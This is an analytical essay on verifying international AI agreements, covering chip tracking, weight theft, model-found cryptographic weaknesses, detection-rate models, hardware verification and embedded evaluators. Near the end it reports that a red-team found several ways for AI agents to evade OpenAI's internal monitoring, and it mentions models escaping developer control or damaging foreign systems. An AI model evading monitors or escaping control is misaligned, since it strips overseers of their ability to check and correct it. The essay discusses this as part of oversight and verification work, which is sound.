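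Algorithms leave even less evidence. A better training method may be a short piece of code or an idea that one researcher can explain to another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes 28 ways to check limits on such research, including several aimed at covert projects. People are probably the most useful sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews. A leak can show that a project exists, but the absence of leaks is weak evidence that there is none. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its scale only when a few of them defected.

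The finished model is even easier to move. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Outsiders cannot count the copies, and even the owner may not know how many exist. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that neither AI companies nor data centres could stop a determined government from stealing weights. A thief would still need many chips to run a large model for thousands of users.

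Anyone with access to a released model can test its abilities. For an unreleased model, outsiders have to rely on the developer, who may not know everything it can do. Even if the developer honestly shared all its test results, an inspector could still miss an ability that nobody had thought to test.

How people use a model is often the hardest thing to observe. Outsiders can see the products that companies sell, but not what an intelligence agency does with a model on its own computers. The victim of a hack may identify the intruder without learning whether a person or a model chose the target.

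### Visible machines with many uses

In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, distinguishability means how easily military use can be told from civilian use. AI scores low because the same chips can run a customer-service program or analyse intercepted messages, even if a satellite can identify the data centre that houses them. Its integration is high and rising, as companies, laboratories and armed forces adopt it. Low distinguishability and high integration put AI in the "dead zone" with cyber weapons, where Vaynman and Volpe expect almost no agreements.

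Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks large clusters are a better prospect for arms control than biotechnology, but a worse one than missile silos. A cluster of thousands of chips needs a lot of power and cooling, depends on a few suppliers, and takes time to build. Epoch finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, which is quick for construction but gives a rival many months to notice.

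What can be hidden depends partly on what a limit covers. Under a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to judge what each machine was for. They would not have to do this if the limit applied to every very large cluster, whoever used it. The Washington Naval Treaty similarly capped each navy's tonnage of capital ships, whatever the ships were for. A limit on all very large clusters would be much easier to check but harder to accept, because data centres earn money, while battleships had no civilian use.

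Integration would remain a problem either way. Daley points out that someone checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. The checker could also store the data and use a better model to extract more from it years later, so the host would have to consider that risk before sharing anything.

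### Which parts lose their value when others know

Much of what AI companies hide consists of ordinary trade secrets, which would still work if a rival learned about them. A company that loses a training method to a competitor can keep using it, but no longer has it to itself. A capability depends on concealment if an opponent who learns about it can make it stop working.

| What a rival learns about | What the rival can do | Does it still work for the owner? |
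|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Estimate capacity, plan an attack | Yes, unless the rival attacks |
| A training method | Copy it | Yes |
| A model's weights | Run the model, look for ways to mislead it | Usually, though a military model could become unreliable |
| A model's general abilities | Prepare for them, try to match them | Yes |
| A flaw the model has found in software or encryption | Repair or replace the system | Only until the repair |

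AI companies have reason to advertise their models' abilities because they need customers and investors. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model widely but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI could announce these abilities without weakening them. But a government that used such a model to find flaws in a rival's networks would have to keep those flaws secret.

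### The encryption weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

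The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Three days before their announcement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice was more alarming, describing a "significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive data. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the weaknesses take great effort to exploit and so mainly endanger secrets that a well-equipped government would want.

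The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses did not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and to switch the most critical ones sooner.

Green and Long observed that an owner who claims a secret capability but withholds the details may not be believed. Here the government supported the claim, and the companies made it more credible by committing to an expensive change. They also had less to gain from complete secrecy than the owner of a unique exploit. If two laboratories had found weaknesses independently, a third might too, and the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States were also working on AI.

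Every rival learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The announcement also came too late to protect some secrets, because a government that has recorded encrypted messages for years could read them if it learned the method, even after everyone had moved to the new standards. The companies did not say whether American agencies might use the weaknesses to read foreign messages in the meantime, and outsiders have no way to check.

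Anthropic had been much more open earlier in the year about two attacks that its researchers found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published both and explained that neither affected systems in use. The difference makes sense because publishing an attack is much safer when nobody relies on its target yet.

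### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic also said it would give only selected organisations access to the model itself, Mythos Preview, because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations could use it to secure their software.

Anthropic disclosed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help, and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic later wrote that it had shown this ability at the launch. The selected organisations could test it on their own software, so they did not have to rely on the company's claim.

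On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months to find and repair flaws. Once they repaired a flaw, nobody could use it against an updated system, but the model could still search for others.

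## Which earlier mechanisms fit advanced AI

Proposals for international agreements on AI vary widely in ambition. Under Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They would halt development in 2035, when models match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the halt, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

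The British government is asking for much less. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

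Plan A depends on each side catching the other if it cheats. The British proposal depends more on governments and companies reporting honestly.

### How much cheating a rival would have to catch

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a closed deal holds only if the monitoring side would notice enough failed attempts to cheat. Rearranging their condition gives the detection rate it needs:

τ ≥ [(δλ(W−V) − k) / (δS) − λ] / (1 − λ)

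For AI, cheating would mean secretly training a model beyond the agreed limit. Cheaper training lowers the cost of a secret effort, k. It also lets a cheater finish sooner, which raises the chance of success in one period, λ. If a better model brought a decisive military lead, the gain from success, W−V, would also be larger.

The table starts from the example used earlier for this model, with δ at 0.95 and S at 2.

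| Case | λ | k | W−V | Detection rate needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.22 |
| Cheating costs a third as much | 0.10 | 0.07 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Cheating succeeds half as fast again | 0.15 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.41 |
| The gain is half as large again | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.44 |
| All three changes together | 0.15 | 0.07 | 12 | 0.84 |

None of the three changes is very large, but together they nearly quadruple the detection rate. If λ stayed at 0.1 and k at 0.2, no amount of monitoring would be enough once the gain passed about 22.

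The surplus could also grow if both governments thought that a race might end in catastrophe, because avoiding the race would be worth more to them. Doubling S to 4 in the last row lowers the required rate from 0.84 to 0.33. Governments that fear the race can therefore accept poorer monitoring, but a government that expects to win safely sees less to gain from a deal.

Detection also has to come early enough for a rival to respond. Gan, an economist, models a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind freeze their AI models but keep installing chips. Because the chips accumulate, a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started at the beginning of the pause, but 5.7 months if it started two years later.

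If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make complying as attractive as cheating. As the window shrinks, m must rise from 0.032 to 0.067 to keep the chance at 32%, which makes monitoring more expensive. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the deal. Halving the cost of monitoring would let cooperation last almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent cooperation from ever starting.

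Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the model, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also leaves out the secrets that monitoring might expose. And a 32% chance of discovery means that a country that cheated would go undetected 68% of the time, which many governments would find intolerable. But Gan is persuasive on the general point that a country can keep the same visible lead and still have less time to respond, because the other side's chips keep accumulating.

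### Counting chips and data centres

The Washington Naval Treaty and the 1972 ceilings on missile submarines limited things that took years to build and that outsiders could see. The number of ships or launch tubes was also a fairly good measure of a navy's strength. Large AI data centres are visible too, but their number becomes a poorer measure of a country's AI capabilities each year, because better training methods get more from the same chips.

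Any limit on training would therefore have to keep falling. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict ceiling on the computation used to train a model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If training efficiency triples every year, as Parshall assumes, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would have to drop to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep ruling out the same capability. A hundred H100 chips, which fit in a shipping container, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five months.

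A limit on training also does not cover improvements made after training. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities without another training run when its owner has it use more computation on each answer.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose dealing with hidden chips by starting inspections at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

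Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first search for sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles. A count could still work for the largest clusters for some years, especially if governments agreed in advance how they would lower the ceiling.

### Promises not to hide

The 1972 promise not to hide weapons from satellites worked fairly well for missile silos, which were hard to hide anyway. A similar promise for AI could forbid putting large data centres underground or disguising their cooling equipment. Companies already build most large data centres in the open, so the rule would require few changes. A disguised site would then be suspicious even if its owner said the disguise was for security.

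Since a building reveals little about the work inside, governments might also exchange electricity data. Satellite images would provide only a rough check on those data, so a site that declared 300 megawatts and used 400 might not stand out. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone constrain hidden computing only weakly, but become much more useful when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

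Exchanging chip logs would resemble the 1991 exchange of missile telemetry. But full records of a training run could disclose the training method and even the model itself, while the telemetry tapes disclosed how a missile performed. Chip logs would also be harder to check, because the owner controls the machines that write them and no rival has an independent recording of what happened inside the data centre. The superpowers could compare the tapes with their own recordings.

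A non-concealment rule therefore suits the outside of a data centre much better than the computing inside it.

### Inspection that reveals only compliance

Managed access worked for missiles in 1987 because a sensor could measure one physical property that distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones. But no single property of a computer shows that a training run complied with the rules. Researchers hope cryptography can provide that evidence.

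*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might check a data centre's work without seeing its code or data. While the data centre runs, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from the code and data in use. A commitment does not reveal those files, but it can later be used to prove that a file matches the original. The owner then sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules. The inspecting side can keep its tests secret, and only the results leave the building.

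The trusted hardware could be the chips themselves or recording devices attached to the network that connects them. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing it to each other. Recording devices might take only months to design and install, and factories could make them with older methods that both countries can inspect. An advanced chip is much harder to trust, because nobody can examine its whole structure without destroying it. China would have good reason to worry about a verification feature inside an American chip.

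Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious work. They assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. Their forecast still depends on equipment that nobody has tested against a determined government.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which might eventually check compliance on its own. The paper covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The table combines these layers, putting whistleblowing and interviews in one row, and adds the neutral data centre.

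| Design | What it would detect | What it might expose | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from the owner's declaration | Models, code and data, if an attacker broke the security | Whether the features would resist a government, and whether buyers could trust the maker |
| Recording devices on networks | Undeclared work, from data passing between chips | The same data, if someone tampered with the device | Whether the traffic can prove that only the declared work ran |
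| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | Computing that the declarations do not account for | A site's activity and the code that inspectors re-run | Whether the sensors and tests would resist deception |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | False declarations and hidden sites | Anything else the staff know | Whether enough people would speak |
| National intelligence | The same | Secrets unrelated to the agreement | How often it would succeed, and whether others would believe it |
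| Neutral data centre | Rule-breaking in the files it receives | Only the results, unless someone broke in | Whether rivals could build one that both trust |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. Hardware-based verification is still at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that chip features need more research before a treaty could rely on them to certify what a chip had done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a network recorder and does not address undeclared chips.

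The most serious objection to all of this is that a government could hide undeclared chips. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration at a known site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a cheat would build a hidden site. Three independent methods, each with a 30% chance of finding it, would together succeed about 66% of the time. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, since a government that silences whistleblowers probably also guards against spies.

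Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the new tools could make rules credible without requiring countries or companies to expose their secrets. That may prove true of ordinary commercial data centres, but armed forces will be harder to persuade because a break-in at the neutral data centre could expose everything they had sent there.

### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

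In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, the numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not the science. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

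Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to limit its models. Even this modest deal makes sense only if each side would rather have warning of what the other is doing than keep the ability to surprise it. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

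Daley argues that better monitoring technology could make such a deal harder, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also reveal other things from the same records. For example, it might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Fearing this, the inspected country hands over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

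Daley is right that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, but it won't always do so. Coe and Vaynman's two requirements show when it would. Suppose inspectors need 40% of a site's records to be confident, and the host can safely share 60%. Better software might let inspectors manage with 20%, but it might also extract more from each record, which would reduce the share the host could safely provide. The deal would survive if the host's limit fell to 30%, but not if it fell to 15%.

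Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that inspectors would receive the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the host could check what they had collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can be done against a hostile government. Filterability also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with information from elsewhere.

He also wants the two countries to test monitoring equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) offers some encouragement, noting that joint American and Soviet experiments changed both sides' views of what instruments could measure in nuclear tests, and that in the mid-1980s Soviet leaders came to think they needed less secrecy. But scientists spent two decades developing monitoring for the later ban on all nuclear tests, and methods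 for AI would be out of date in far less time.

### Keeping chips and models from rivals

Western export controls could slow Soviet submarine quieting only while a few companies made the necessary machines and every supplier's government blocked their sale. The advanced chip industry is concentrated enough to meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet, and smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China. Export controls on chips have probably slowed China, but they have not cut off its supply.

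Controls on chips also encourage China to build its own chip industry without giving it a reason to accept limits on its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests offering China better chips in return for checks on how buyers use them. Such checks would let the United States replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies would sell more. China might accept, though the offer will become less attractive as its own chip industry improves.

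*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that an agreement could be unnecessary if strict chip controls and very strong protection for model weights kept the United States in the lead. That level of protection does not exist yet, and even a secure lead would not address the dangers of America's own models.

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft of its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, which let customers use a model without receiving a copy. It also exempts technology that is already public.

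Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists some of the outright bans, which apply to the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and to AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

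The distinction between a copy and an interface is sensible, because a company can cut off a customer's access but can't recall a downloaded model. The draft does more to protect Chinese secrets than to hold back other countries' AI, because a rival that can't obtain a Chinese model can usually find or train another, whereas ASML's machines have no close substitute.

### Banning certain uses

Bans on using a weapon have held best when the victim could see the violation and retaliate. Britain and Germany could do both if attacked with gas in the Second World War, but Ukraine was much less able to when hackers cut off its power.

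For AI, a rule that protects a target would work better than one that bans a tool. Everyone can see that a hospital's computers have stopped working, but the hospital may never learn whether a person or a model planned the attack. Under a ban on AI attacks, the attacker could therefore deny using AI as well as deny the attack itself. Governments could agree that existing protections apply regardless of how the attacker chose the target.

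A few decisions may be important enough to justify a rule about AI itself. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to reveal anything about its command systems, and neither can check that the other keeps its word. The promise is still believable because both countries have strong reasons of their own to keep it.

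Detailed rules for AI-guided weapons would be much harder to enforce. Harack and colleagues expect that, for technical and political reasons, governments could verify such rules only to a limited extent even after five years of work. An army would have to show how its weapons behave, and an enemy could use that information to defeat them.

Use bans also do not prevent accidents. A model that escaped its developer's control could cause harm without anyone having decided to use it. Only limits on developing or running such models could address that danger, so a use ban alone would not be enough for an AI agreement.

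### Pledges without a treaty

In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew most nuclear weapons from their ships without a treaty. Their navies could manage without many of them, and either country could have put them back. AI laboratories have begun to make similar voluntary pledges, such as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's plan to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

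These were limits on release. Each company kept its model and could go on improving it, so it gave up some sales but little capability. A company that pledged to stop training would give up far more, because competitors could catch up.

Gan's model suggests that a leader that paused would have more time than it might think before a follower caught up. A follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. This might be long enough for the leader to pause and see whether the follower does the same. But if the follower makes all its progress through its own research, it needs only six months, or 4.4 if it has as much computing power as the leader. A government would have to decide whether to pause without knowing which of these figures was most accurate.

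Slowing down can also backfire. In Gan's example, some national safety rules lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's, because the follower keeps racing and catches up when both have very powerful models. A short unilateral pause with an invitation to match it is therefore easier to justify than a permanent unilateral slowdown.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The security firm FireEye could report a fall in Chinese hacking because it saw its customers' networks and had no government sources to protect. Independent evaluators are now in a similar position inside some AI companies. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given access much like that of its own staff to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require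 narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

A test of OpenAI's internal monitoring shows what such access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. The researchers also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Outsiders could not have found these gaps from satellite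 images or by testing a released model.

The companies invited the evaluators, and a company could withdraw its invitation when it had the most to hide. Outsiders would at least notice if the evaluators left, and would probably ask why. But a secret government project need not admit evaluators or tell anyone that it exists.

A rival government may not believe embedded evaluators either. As with FireEye, China has little reason to trust what Americans report about their own side. Egel and Vaynman say that a third-party monitor must convince every side that it can both detect violations and keep secrets. An international team might manage this. For now, embedded evaluators are more useful for informing the public and their own government than for reassuring China.

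### Conduct rules and hotlines

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked because both navies wanted to avoid collisions and could see when a captain broke the rules. AI agents that work on the open internet create a similar risk, since one might damage a foreign system without any government intending it. Both governments would want to know quickly whether the damage was an accident or an attack.

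A hotline would let the agent's home government warn the victim, help to shut the agent down and share enough records to explain what happened. The two governments could also agree to make companies report serious incidents within a fixed time. None of this would require anyone to reveal how a model works. The parts of the British proposal on incidents and human oversight wouldn't require it either, which makes them more likely to win wide support than a limit on chips.

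A government could abuse the arrangement by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. The victim could judge the government by how fast it responded and whether the attack stopped, without having to believe its explanation. The United States and China agreed to a similar review in 2015, covering how each handled the other's requests for help in dealing with hacking. A government that repeatedly reported accidents that served its interests would soon lose credibility.

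More ambitious schemes would detect AI emergencies automatically by monitoring computer activity. Harack and colleagues think governments could not verify these schemes today but might be able to in five years. Governments can use hotlines without waiting for such verification, but hotlines can only help after something has gone wrong.

### Where the comparisons break down

Governments owned the battleships, missiles and submarines they agreed to limit, but private companies build the leading AI models, often on rented computers, and use the same machines to serve customers. An agreement would bind governments, but as Daley notes, laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers would have to carry out much of it, and each has its own secrets. If one of these companies broke the rules, other countries would have to decide whether the company's government was involved. *Verifying International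 Agreements on AI* suggests making governments report violations by their own companies. A government that repeatedly failed to report violations it must have known about would look complicit.

Private ownership has advantages too. Companies want to sell their models abroad, so they have more reason than a weapons laboratory to accept outside checks. Their employees can also resign and talk.

The ease of copying models is a bigger problem. Egel and Vaynman note that the superpowers signed new treaties despite Soviet cheating on earlier ones. This was workable because the Soviet Union could stop a violation or dismantle an illegal radar station. Nobody can prove that the last copy of a model is gone. Daley therefore argues that an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run after it has finished can report it, but too late to serve as a warning. Running a large model for many users still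 takes a lot of chips, so limits on computing could restrict what a cheat did with it, but they would do little about a model that was dangerous even with few users.

AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. The Washington treaty's limits made sense for more than a decade because battleships changed slowly. A limit on training could be too loose within a year or two, and each revision would reopen the argument over what inspectors may see. Governments could let a technical body lower the limit on a schedule, but this would give that body power over one of their most valuable industries.

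*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that no agreement is likely to keep a given capability out of reach forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. It suggests using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before others have the same abilities. If governments needed more time, they could try to slow chip manufacturing and the most expensive research, but this would seriously harm everyone who uses AI for other purposes.
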